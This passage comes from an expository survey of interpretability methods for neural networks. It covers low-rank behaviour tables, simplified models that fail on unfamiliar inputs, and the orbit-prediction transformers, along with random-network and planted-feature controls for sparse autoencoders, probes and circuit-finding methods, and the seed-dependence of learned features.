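She measures the first two entries of a third row and finds (2, 1). Only 2r₁ + r₂ begins this way, so she predicts that the missing entries are 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 and 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. She measures them and finds (5, 5).

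She might now think that whatever produced the table contains r₁ and r₂ and combines them with weights of 2 and 1. But she could have described the table with a different pair of rows:

s₁ = (1, −1, 1, −2)

s₂ = (0, 1, 1, 3)

The third row is 2s₁ + 3s₂, which is again (2, 1, 5, 5). Here s₁ is just r₁ − r₂. In general, if Φ holds the numbers for the histories, Ψ holds the numbers for the columns, and R is any invertible d × d matrix, then

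ΦΨ = (ΦR)(R⁻¹Ψ)

Both sides predict the same value for every entry, so measuring more of the table can't favour either. Successful prediction identifies the space that the rows lie in, but it doesn't single out a set of axes within that space. The refusal researcher has the same problem, because if a weighted sum of her three numbers predicts refusal, so does a weighted sum of any three independent mixtures of them.

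The table does not identify the machine that produced it either. Golowich and colleagues proved that a language model's tables have rank at most d if and only if a particular simple recurrent network with d hidden numbers can produce the same probabilities. This network keeps a list of numbers, x, and updates it after every token:

zₜ ~ softmax(Bₜxₜ₋₁),  xₜ = A(zₜ, t)xₜ₋₁

The network draws each token z from probabilities that depend on x, then multiplies x by a matrix A, which depends only on that token and its position. It has no attention or MLPs. If a transformer's tables had rank exactly d, this network would match the transformer on every possible text of the relevant length, including nonsense. No test of behaviour could then distinguish the two, even one using inputs unlike anything in training.

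Real models are only approximately low-rank, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. The later paper extends part of the theory to approximate cases, but its guarantee requires the error to fall much faster with rank than it does in practice.

### Two readings of low rank

The theorem supports the sceptical view that low rank is a property of the model's behaviour and reveals nothing about its architecture. A comparison between models also supports this view. Golowich and colleagues tested four transformers and Mamba-1.4b, which has a different architecture. For every pair of models, the low-rank approximations captured much the same relations between histories. This similarity most likely comes from the text the models learned to predict.

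On the other reading, low rank is a substantial discovery about trained networks, because nothing guarantees it in advance. Before training, OLMo-1b's exponent was about 0.374, below the threshold. The error of a low-rank approximation fell sharply early in training, then rose slowly towards its final value.

The output layer does not explain low rank either. This layer computes the scores for the next token from a limited list of numbers, which restricts the rank of a table with no futures in it. But the restriction disappears when the columns include longer futures. Suppose the output layer uses a single number, c, and the only tokens are a and b. The model could compute these values after two tokens:

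| History | Future a | Future b |
|---|---|---|
| a | c = 1 | c = 0 |
| b | c = 0 | c = 1 |

This table has rank two, although the output layer has rank one. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the histories and futures are each two tokens long, the rank could reach ten billion.

The two readings are compatible. Training gives a model an orderly input-output function, and any correct account of the model's mechanism has to explain that order. The pattern is real by Dennett's definition, but it is a pattern in the input-output function, and the proof about recurrent networks shows that very different computations could produce it.

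### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A description made by simplifying a network's internal values can match the network on familiar inputs but diverge from it on new ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of this in small two-layer transformers that predicted strings of nested brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, and those in the training data had up to ten levels of nesting.

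To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The trained models did this perfectly on new strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training with other bracket types. They were almost perfect on new arrangements, and right about 75 per cent of the time on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

The second attention layer found the open bracket by comparing a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a list for each earlier position (the key). Friedman and colleagues collected queries and keys from 1,000 training strings and kept only the four directions along which they varied most. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On unfamiliar ones, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. Anyone who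 relied on the simplified model would therefore have underestimated how well the original generalises.

The representations varied little along the discarded directions, but those directions still mattered. The strongest directions captured coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which may be enough for easier strings, but the original model also relied on finer distinctions between depths. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model did badly at some depths just beyond the training range, where the original succeeded.

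Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that did not depend on any data. The original model spreads attention over several positions, and they moved all of it to the highest-scoring one. This one-hot version closely matched the original on unfamiliar arrangements. On deeper strings, however, it was slightly more accurate than the original, which sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but still made errors because it also attended to others. The simplification therefore made the model appear to generalise better than it does.

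Choosing the directions from more varied strings might reduce the first error but not remove it, because a feature can be important for new cases and still account for little of the variation between activations. Avoiding data altogether, as the one-hot version does, is not a complete solution either. That version passed one test on unfamiliar inputs but failed another, so passing one such test is not enough to show that a description will generalise.

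The researchers found similar gaps in four-layer models that predicted Java code one character at a time. Simplifying one attention head at a time made less difference on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had not seen in training. The most sensitive head seemed to copy words from earlier in the code. When the original model correctly repeated a word, the simplified version matched it 75 per cent of the time on Java but as little as 61 per cent on other languages. They found no clear gap for Java with deeper nesting, perhaps because other clues in human-written code help to predict the right bracket.

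### Tests on larger models

More recent studies have found that descriptions of larger models also depend on the inputs researchers use. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied circuits in GPT-2 and in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They created variants of the same task, found a separate circuit for each, and tested whether one variant's circuit could reproduce the model's behaviour on another variant about as well as that variant's own circuit.

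Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 passed in both directions. Another 86 passed in one direction, and 7 in neither. In one task, the prompt listed objects in boxes and the model had to predict what a particular box contained. On a scale where 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the model's preference for the right answer, the circuit for the first object in the list scored 0.93 on new prompts about the first object but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. But all nine pairs for a task about repeating sequences passed in both directions.

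If a circuit found on prompts about the first object fails on prompts about the eighth, it is not a general account of how the model finds an object in a box. It may still be correct for the first object, since the model may process the two differently. Testing it on more prompts about the first object would not reveal this limit.

A circuit can also pass because it combines two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues gave a circuit-finding method an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about boxes. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuits found for each task alone scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks, but −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's. Almost all the mixed circuit's connections were also in at least one single-task circuit. Its high scores on new examples of both tasks were therefore not evidence that the tasks share a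 single mechanism.

Learned features do not necessarily generalise better than raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes on SAE latents with probes on raw activations, using eight data sets whose test examples differed systematically from the training examples, such as by being in another language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE probes often did worse. If the latents were the network's own variables, one might expect the SAE probes to do better, although an SAE can also lose information that a probe needs.

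Researchers can also search for the inputs on which a description is least accurate. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for SAEs and transcoders trained on GPT-2. For the SAE in layer 1, it proves that the average error on such inputs is less than 1, with each input's error measured as the largest difference in any single coordinate. Manipulating GPT-2's input can also produce differences of that size in the model itself. The errors are larger in later layers, arguably too large for a meaningful interpretation, and generally worse for transcoders. This is a severe test, and such inputs may be very rare in practice. It matters most to people who want an interpretation to hold against deliberate attempts to break it.

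Some predictions also succeed on unfamiliar inputs, such as those Huang and colleagues based on causal mechanisms. Tests on unfamiliar inputs can therefore distinguish better descriptions from worse ones.

### Orbits without Newton's law

In these experiments, researchers tested simplified descriptions of a network. The same question arises about the network itself, which may predict its data without having learned the process that produced them. Similarly, Johannes Kepler could predict planetary orbits very accurately by describing them as ellipses, before Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems.

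In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on planetary orbits from ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

To test whether the model had learned Newton's law, they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. They reasoned that a model that already organised orbits by Newton's law should learn this easily. They gave it the correct forces at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The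 program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance. When a simpler model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law every time.

The force predictions for our solar system were poor even though the researchers had rescaled the forces on each planet, which removes the effect of its mass. This addresses a possible objection that the test was unfair. The force on a planet depends on its mass, which cannot be determined from the orbits alone because a planet much lighter than its sun follows practically the same orbit whatever its mass. The researchers also trained a model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. The formula for its forces was still wrong, with the force falling exponentially with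 distance.

A stronger objection is that further training shows what a model learns easily, which may not reveal how it predicted orbits before that training. Vafa and colleagues chose this approach partly because a network's internal mechanisms are hard to analyse and partly because people use such models for new tasks. Their result is good evidence that the model had not learned Newton's law in a form it could reuse, but weaker evidence about how it predicted the orbits.

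Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a model can predict well without learning the whole process. They took a model trained to predict moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained mistakes, but even those with mistakes frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real boards. Training a model to predict the next move rewards it for tracking differences between boards that affect the legal moves, and rewards it less for tracking other differences.

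### Two good predictors with different contents

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the orbit model had failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval as a separate token, so the model had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training to make the model robust to its own small errors.

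They then varied how many past positions the model could see, and used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities inside it. One set described the shape and orientation of the ellipse, and the other described the force. The table gives the share of variance that the best probes explained.

| Positions visible to the model | Ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% | about 90% |
| 2 | about 90% | 99.9% |

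The first model seems to fit a curve to the whole path, as Kepler did, while the second seems to calculate forces from the planet's latest movement. Two successive positions are in principle enough to calculate either set of quantities, so missing information alone does not explain the difference.

The model that seemed to fit ellipses was also more accurate over long periods, because noise in a few positions affects a whole curve less than it affects a calculation from two points. Someone who chose between the models by their accuracy on more orbits of the same kind would therefore have chosen the one that looks less like Newtonian mechanics. So better prediction can favour a computation further from the process that generated the data, though this doesn't mean the model describes the data any less well.

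Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for understanding the mechanism. They expect a model based on forces to work better in radically unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. One such situation would be adding a second star, which would bend the planet's path away from an ellipse. A model that had learned Newton's law in general could add the second star's pull to the first. But this model was trained only on orbits around a single sun of fixed strength, so it might have learned only how that sun pulls on a planet.

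### Which held-out tests discriminate

A held-out test uses data that played no part in making the description. It can separate two accounts of a network only if they lead to different expectations about the result. If one account treats the description as structure and the other treats it as a summary, a success changes the odds between them by the factor

P(success | structure) / P(success | summary)

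Suppose a faithful description has a 99 per cent chance of passing a test on familiar inputs, and a good summary has a 97 per cent chance. Passing then multiplies the odds in favour of structure by only 1.02. If the chances on well-chosen unfamiliar inputs were 90 and 30 per cent, passing would triple the odds. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a modest success on a hard test can be stronger evidence than near-perfect agreement on an easy one.

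| What is new in the test | What a success counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs from the same source | Memorised data and lucky fits | Any good summary of that source |
| Inputs from a different source | Summaries that rely on regularities found only in the original source | Different mechanisms that behave alike on both sources |
| Values inside the network | Mechanisms that behave alike but take different steps | Whether the network uses those values |

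New inputs from the same source are the weakest test for telling structure from summary, because the regularities that made a summary accurate are still present. The four-dimensional bracket model passed this test, and so did the circuit for the first object in a list. Inputs from a different source are a better test if they break one of those regularities while the network still behaves in an orderly way. If the network produces only noise on the new inputs, there is little for either account to predict. Researchers therefore have to choose inputs on which the rival accounts predict different behaviour, as Li and colleagues did with bracket strings for which counting and nesting give opposite answers.

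Neuroscientists have developed a related test that also penalises unnecessary parts. They often describe the activity of many neurons with a few hidden variables, and judge the description by how well it predicts held-back recordings. *When predict can also explain* (2024) used simulated data, where the true variables were known, to show that a description can score highly on this usual test even if its hidden variables include arbitrary extra activity. It proposed learning the link between the hidden variables and the held-back recordings from only a few trials. Among descriptions with nearly perfect scores on the usual test, those with extra activity then did worse, presumably because a few trials are not enough to learn which variables to ignore. The same method could help compare dictionaries of features, though a description without unnecessary parts could still have the wrong axes.

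Only measurements inside the network can distinguish mechanisms that behave identically on every input. These measurements can support or refute a proposed mechanism because it specifies internal values, but they can do neither for a table of outputs. If a transformer worked like the simple recurrent network, researchers should be able to find the recurrent network's list of hidden numbers in the transformer's activations and predict how each new token would change them. An internal prediction is most convincing when researchers state it before they look, because a flexible enough probe can find many quantities after the fact.

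The refusal researcher has already predicted the model's response to unfamiliar kinds of request, which most simple summaries could not do. To argue for her three numbers over their mixtures, she needs a prediction that depends on the choice of axes. For example, she could predict that a particular neuron in a later layer responds to one of the numbers but not to the other two. If she is right, the network probably processes that number separately. She would still have to check that the neuron helps produce the refusal, since Li and colleagues found attention heads that predicted a model's behaviour but had almost no measurable effect on it.

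## Controls with networks whose structure is absent or known

A successful test is evidence of structure only if the test would probably have failed without that structure. Researchers can check this by running the same test on networks they understand. The test should fail on a negative control, which is a network that lacks the structure, and succeed on a positive control, which is a network known to have it. Both controls are necessary because a method that always finds structure, or never does, would still pass one of them.

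### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a negative control on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They used language models from the Pythia family, choosing ones with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the residual stream of several versions of each:

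- the ordinary trained model
- the model before any training
- the trained model with random numbers in place of its weights, matched to the mean and variance of each original matrix
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors
- the trained model with a new random vector for every token each time it occurs, so that its input is noise

For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents from the texts that activated them. It then used each description to predict whether the latent was active at marked tokens in a passage, and the accuracy of these predictions gave the description's score. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise version were close to chance. In many settings, the SAEs also reconstructed the random networks' activations about as well as the trained network's. The gap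 in description scores was wider in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The scores are therefore least able to distinguish trained from random networks in the larger models, where researchers rely on them most.

A random network's activations still have some structure, because its input is real text. The word "coffee" produces the same vector each time it enters the network, and the random layers transform that vector in a consistent way. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for "coffee", and a language model can describe that latent correctly, even though the random network has learned nothing.

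Heap and colleagues suggest two ways in which this could happen. The input may already be a sum of a few directions, which random layers preserve. If x = Dz, where z is a sparse list and D is a dictionary, then multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The list z is unchanged, and WD is a new dictionary. Alternatively, random layers may make activations sparser than their input. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a random MLP. SAEs could describe the output almost as sparsely when the input was unstructured noise as when it was a sum of sparse features. The researchers found some evidence for both explanations and did not decide between them.

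One measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. Let pᵢ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token i, in the texts that activate it most. The entropy

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

is 0 bits for a latent that responds only to "coffee", and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight different tokens. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it was generally lower, and the latents did not become more complex with depth. But entropy was also high in the noise version, where latents respond to no token consistently, so a high value suggests an abstract feature only if the latent also has an accurate description.

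Heap and colleagues' result casts doubt on high average description scores as evidence of learned computation, but they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing real in trained models. An SAE on a random network may even correctly describe what that network does, which is mostly to pass on the identity of each token. The result may also be specific to text. Earlier work on models that play board games found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, perhaps because useful concepts in chess do not correspond to single rare tokens.

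### Dictionaries that cannot learn

One can also keep the trained network and randomise the description. Tigges and colleagues did this for neurons by comparing them with random directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did it for SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by limiting how much parts of them could learn. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed at their random starting values, and only the encoder, which decides when each latent is active, could learn. In another, the directions could move, but only within a fixed cosine similarity of where they started. In a third, the encoder's directions stayed random.

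The table gives results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, using one SAE design with about 74,000 latents. Probing accuracy is how often the single best latent correctly predicts a concept such as a person's profession, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The editing score is measured by swapping latents between, for example, Paris and Tokyo. It averages how often the swap changes the intended fact (Paris is now in Japan) and how often it leaves other facts unchanged (people there still speak French).

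| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 72% | 0.72 |
| Directions within 0.8 of a random start | 79% | 66% | 0.73 |
| Directions within 0.95 of a random start | 69% | 64% | 0.68 |
| Directions fixed at random | 43% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 48% | 64% | 0.64 |

The table only partly supports the claim by Korznikov and colleagues that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. The baselines that come closest are the ones whose directions can move, and a minimum cosine of 0.8 with the starting point lets them move far. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, such a direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. These dictionaries can therefore learn a good deal about the activations,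 even if they cannot line up exactly with a particular feature. The stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the 0.6 to 0.31, so the high editing score in that row is better evidence for the claim.

Editing scores also look better than they are, because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. In a layer of Llama-3-8B, a frozen SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, while the fully trained one scored 0.527. The 0.56 for fixed random directions is therefore closer to the 0.5 for no change than to the fully trained SAE's 0.72. In probing, however, random directions kept about three quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, probably because a few of the tens of thousands of latents will track almost any concept by chance.

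Across three layers in two models, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Training therefore improves an SAE, but a good score means little without a random dictionary's score on the same test for comparison. For example, the average description score was 0.88 for an SAE with the looser limit on its directions and 0.90 for the fully trained one.

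### Random labels for probes

Researchers who use probes faced a similar difficulty earlier. A probe that predicts whether each word is a noun or a verb might read this from the activations, or it might memorise a part of speech for each word. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to tell these apart. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. Since the labels have no meaning, a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its label. They defined

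selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a linear probe identifies the part of speech 95 per cent of the time and the random label 60 per cent of the time, while a larger probe scores 97 and 92 per cent. The larger probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 35 for the linear one. Its accuracy could come mostly from memorising words, so it is weaker evidence of how the network organises grammar.

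High selectivity doesn't show that the network uses the information. It also doesn't show that training put the information there, because the control task changes the labels and not the network. Comparing the trained network with a random one can test the effect of training.

The refusal researcher could use both. With 4,000 numbers for each of 1,000 requests, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels perfectly, even ones assigned by coin toss. Her success with new requests already rules out such a chance fit. She could then randomise the model's weights, keep the original model's decisions as the labels, and look for three directions in the randomised copy that predict them. If those directions worked nearly as well, her three numbers might only track words that often appear in harmful requests.

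### Networks with a known circuit

Positive controls need a network whose workings are known, and the surest way to get one is to build it. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns short, readable programs into transformer weights, such as a program that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". *Tracr* compares ordinary interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without ever being able to point it at a familiar shape.

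Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and no features in superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to carry out the same programs with the same circuits, and published 86 of them. Suppose a program counts the x's in a text and divides by the text's length, and the researchers have assigned the counting to one attention head. They run the network on one text, replace that head's activations with those from a second text, and train the network to output the second text's count divided by the first text's length. They also replace the activations of heads with no assigned role, and penalise the network if its output changes. Without this penalty, the unassigned parts still affected the output.

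The resulting circuits are known only in a limited sense. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing the activations of parts outside the circuit with those from other texts, or with averages, had almost no effect, but setting some of them to zero did. They acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider setting activations to zero unreliable.

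*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard et al., 2026) reran the standard circuit-finding methods on 16 networks of this kind. ACDC removes connections one at a time and checks the effect. EAP estimates all the effects at once from gradients, and EAP-IG refines that estimate by averaging gradients over several points. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches connections off while preserving the network's behaviour. The middle columns of the table show the median result when each method could choose no more connections than the true circuit has. The last column shows how well the circuits preserve the network's behaviour, averaged over many circuit sizes, where 1 is ideal.

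| Method | True connections found | Chosen connections that are true | Behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 56% | 71% | 0.956 |
| EAP | 59% | 60% | 0.831 |
| EAP-IG | 58% | 58% | 0.945 |
| Subnetwork probing | 47% | 50% | 0.952 |

The true circuit typically contains 5.7 per cent of a network's connections, so the three best methods find about ten times as many as random guessing would. But they miss more than 40 per cent of a circuit, even in very small networks that perform a single task. The methods that preserve behaviour best do not always find the most true connections. EAP found slightly more than any other method but preserved behaviour least well, while subnetwork probing did nearly the opposite.

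These failures do not show up in AUROC, a more common measure that takes every possible cutoff into account. Tan and colleagues found median AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98 for ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG. Suppose, for example, that 57 of 1,000 connections are true, and a method ranks 57 false connections first and the 57 true ones next. Its AUROC is 0.94, because the true connections still outrank most of the false ones. But a circuit of the right size, made from the top 57, would contain no true connections.

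Researchers can also use known circuits to test the scores they rely on when the true circuit is unknown. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, altered known circuits by swapping some of their parts for others, keeping each circuit the same size. They then compared two ways of ranking the circuits. The first was the usual faithfulness score, which measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the whole model's when the activations outside the circuit are replaced. The second was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on new prompts, always using activations from other prompts as the replacements.

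When the faithfulness score also used activations from other prompts, it was higher for the worse of two altered circuits in 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of pairs, depending on the *InterpBench* task. With the rest of the network set to zero, this rose to about 70 per cent in two of the ten tasks. In one of those two, an altered circuit scored higher than the known one in 72 per cent of comparisons. The altered circuits that scored higher matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average.

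That comparison is somewhat unfair to the score that uses zeros, because Gupta and colleagues trained these networks to ignore replacement values from other texts, not zeros. But that training cannot fully explain the result. In an ordinary language model with a published circuit for comparing years, the score based on zeros ranked an altered circuit above the published one in 56 per cent of comparisons. Geng and colleagues think the replaced values change the conditions in which the circuit operates. In support of this, they found that restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 misranked pairs they tested.

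### Planted features

To test dictionaries, researchers can generate artificial activations from directions they have chosen and see whether an SAE recovers those directions. In Korznikov and colleagues' simplest test, where 3,200 planted features were equally common, one SAE design found nearly all of them and others found almost none. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the other three found between 7 and 9 per cent. Nearly all the features the SAEs found were among the most common, which agrees with Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's theory that SAEs recover features in order of frequency.

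Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many of the features form hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" could be active only when "dog" is. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and matched each latent to the planted feature it resembled most. They then calculated each latent's F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present).

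The best SAE design averaged about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. A linear readout could therefore recover these features almost perfectly, and the SAEs fell short because they had to find them without labels. A dictionary of 4,096 latents also has to leave out or mix together many of the 16,384 features. Researchers expect real language models to have more features than any SAE has latents, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't regard this as a flaw in the test.

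The matching pursuit SAE selects its latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits the part of the activations not yet reconstructed. It reconstructed the activations better than any other design, but its latents matched the planted features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further while its latents matched the features even less well, because it used accidental overlaps between features to fit the activations more closely. In a real network, researchers can measure only the reconstruction, so they would have taken this change for an improvement.

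Researchers can also use planted features to test which benchmarks are reliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines six measures from the most widely used set of SAE tests. Two of them gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained, at least at some settings. One of these two, when computed with many latents, also correlated negatively with the true quality of SAEs on artificial data. The most reliable measure was a probing test that covers 113 data sets instead of the usual five, but even this test did not reliably rank SAEs of similar design. Chanin could not check the editing score against planted features, because it requires a real language model with facts to edit.

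### A geometry predicted in advance

The structure of a compiled network is known because someone built it in. Other researchers train transformers in the ordinary way on artificial data and use theory to predict what structure they should contain.

The data come from a hidden Markov process, a machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits tokens that depend on its state. Suppose a machine has two states, A and B. In state A it emits "x" with probability 0.9 and "y" with probability 0.1, and in state B the probabilities are reversed. After each token it switches state with probability 0.2. An observer who sees only the tokens can never be certain of the state, but can keep a belief, which is a probability for each state. If b is the belief written as a list, the belief after token z is

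b′ = bT_z / (sum of the entries of bT_z)

where T_z is a table of the probabilities that the machine, starting in one state, emits z and moves to another. An observer who starts at 50 per cent for A will believe in A with probability 0.74 after "x". After "xy" this falls to 0.34, but after "yx" it is 0.66, so the order matters. The belief contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future.

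With three states, each belief is a point in a triangle. Each new token maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it, and the possible beliefs after long texts can form a fractal. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on a three-state process called Mess3 and looked for a two-dimensional projection of its final activations that reproduced the predicted shape. They found one that closely resembled the fractal, and the match was closer when the loss was lower.

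This is one of the most convincing positive results in the field because the transformer was trained only to predict the next token, without access to the hidden states, and the theory predicted the shape before anyone examined the activations. A linear projection is also too simple to turn an arbitrary cloud of points into a detailed fractal. Even an untrained network would carry some information about recent tokens, and therefore about the belief, but the link between a closer match and lower loss suggests that training improves the match.

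The result is much weaker evidence about how the network arrives at its belief. The formula updates the belief after each token, much like the simple recurrent network that Golowich and colleagues used in their proof. A transformer processes many positions in parallel and has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot repeat such an update once per token through a long text. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that attention moves information around within the space of beliefs and that the final geometry is built from there. This proposal also leads to predictions about the intermediate activations. The paper notes that the final geometry doesn't depend on the architecture and that recurrent networks have it too. Finding the beliefs in a network therefore cannot reveal how it computed them, because recurrent networks and transformers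 reach the same beliefs by different steps.

The projection also shows only that the belief is accessible, not that later calculations use it. Nobody knows what hidden process, if any, generates ordinary text, so researchers cannot yet use the theory to predict the shape in a large language model.

### Whether the results carry over

All these positive controls are much simpler than the language models people use. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes continuing concerns that results on synthetic benchmarks may not transfer to naturally trained transformers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include in artificial data. Every feature in their own data is a single direction, so the data contains nothing like the circles that represent days of the week in real networks.

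Gupta and colleagues made their networks more realistic than compiled ones. The weights they examined had a distribution much closer to an ordinary trained network's than to a compiled one's. When they removed the parts that ACDC rejected, accuracy also fell in a pattern closer to that of ordinary networks. They accept that their networks are very small and each perform only one task, but describe the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, reasoning that a method that cannot find the right circuit there will not find it in a leading language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue similarly that an SAE that fails when features are linear directions is unlikely to work when they may not be.

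This is a good reason to take failures seriously, but a method can also fail because of a peculiarity of the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks until they made no errors. This may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly, and those methods might do better on an ordinary network. A failure is more convincing if it also appears in real models. For example, researchers had already found the gap between SAEs and supervised probes in language models before Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reproduced it with planted features.

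A success on artificial data is weaker evidence. The TopK design found nearly all the planted features only when they were equally common. On a real language model's activations, frozen versions of it remained competitive with the fully trained one, and Korznikov and colleagues concluded that its earlier success was an artefact of the simple setting. More realistic controls would help, such as the networks Gupta and colleagues suggest training, which would each contain many known circuits and test whether a method can separate one mechanism from the others.

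## Whether there is only one such description

Even if a description predicts well and beats its controls, another description could do equally well. If the two disagree about the network's parts or steps, their fit can't show which one the network uses. A researcher who has found only one of them may not know the other exists.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and stated assumptions allow only one value for it. Interpretability researchers ignore differences in the order of a dictionary's directions and in their scale, since doubling a direction's length while halving the values of its latent changes nothing. A dictionary is therefore identifiable if all the solutions that meet the criteria are the same up to reordering and rescaling. Mixing directions together does count as a difference, so a low-rank table identifies a space but not its axes.

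Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so researchers usually test whether repeated training runs find the same ones. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) treats this consistency as a prerequisite for finding the true directions. If two runs find different directions, at least one run is wrong. Both may be wrong even when they agree, because the training objective they share could have led them to the same mistake.

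### Training the same dictionary twice

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on one MLP of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired the latents one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

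Some of the unshared latents had accurate descriptions. For example, one SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other had no similar latent. Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no match in the other eight. A single run therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find.

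The overlap also depended on how the researchers trained the SAEs. It fell when they used larger dictionaries or let more latents be active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with the usual sparsity penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest values. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs trained with the penalty had found more than 90 per cent of latents in common. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports that only 21 per cent of features recurred across three seeds in a small clinical model.

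Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) investigated the source of the disagreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent in one SAE had a close match in the other 95. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 per cent of them, but few latents were near that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The 75 per cent is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and let several latents match the same one.

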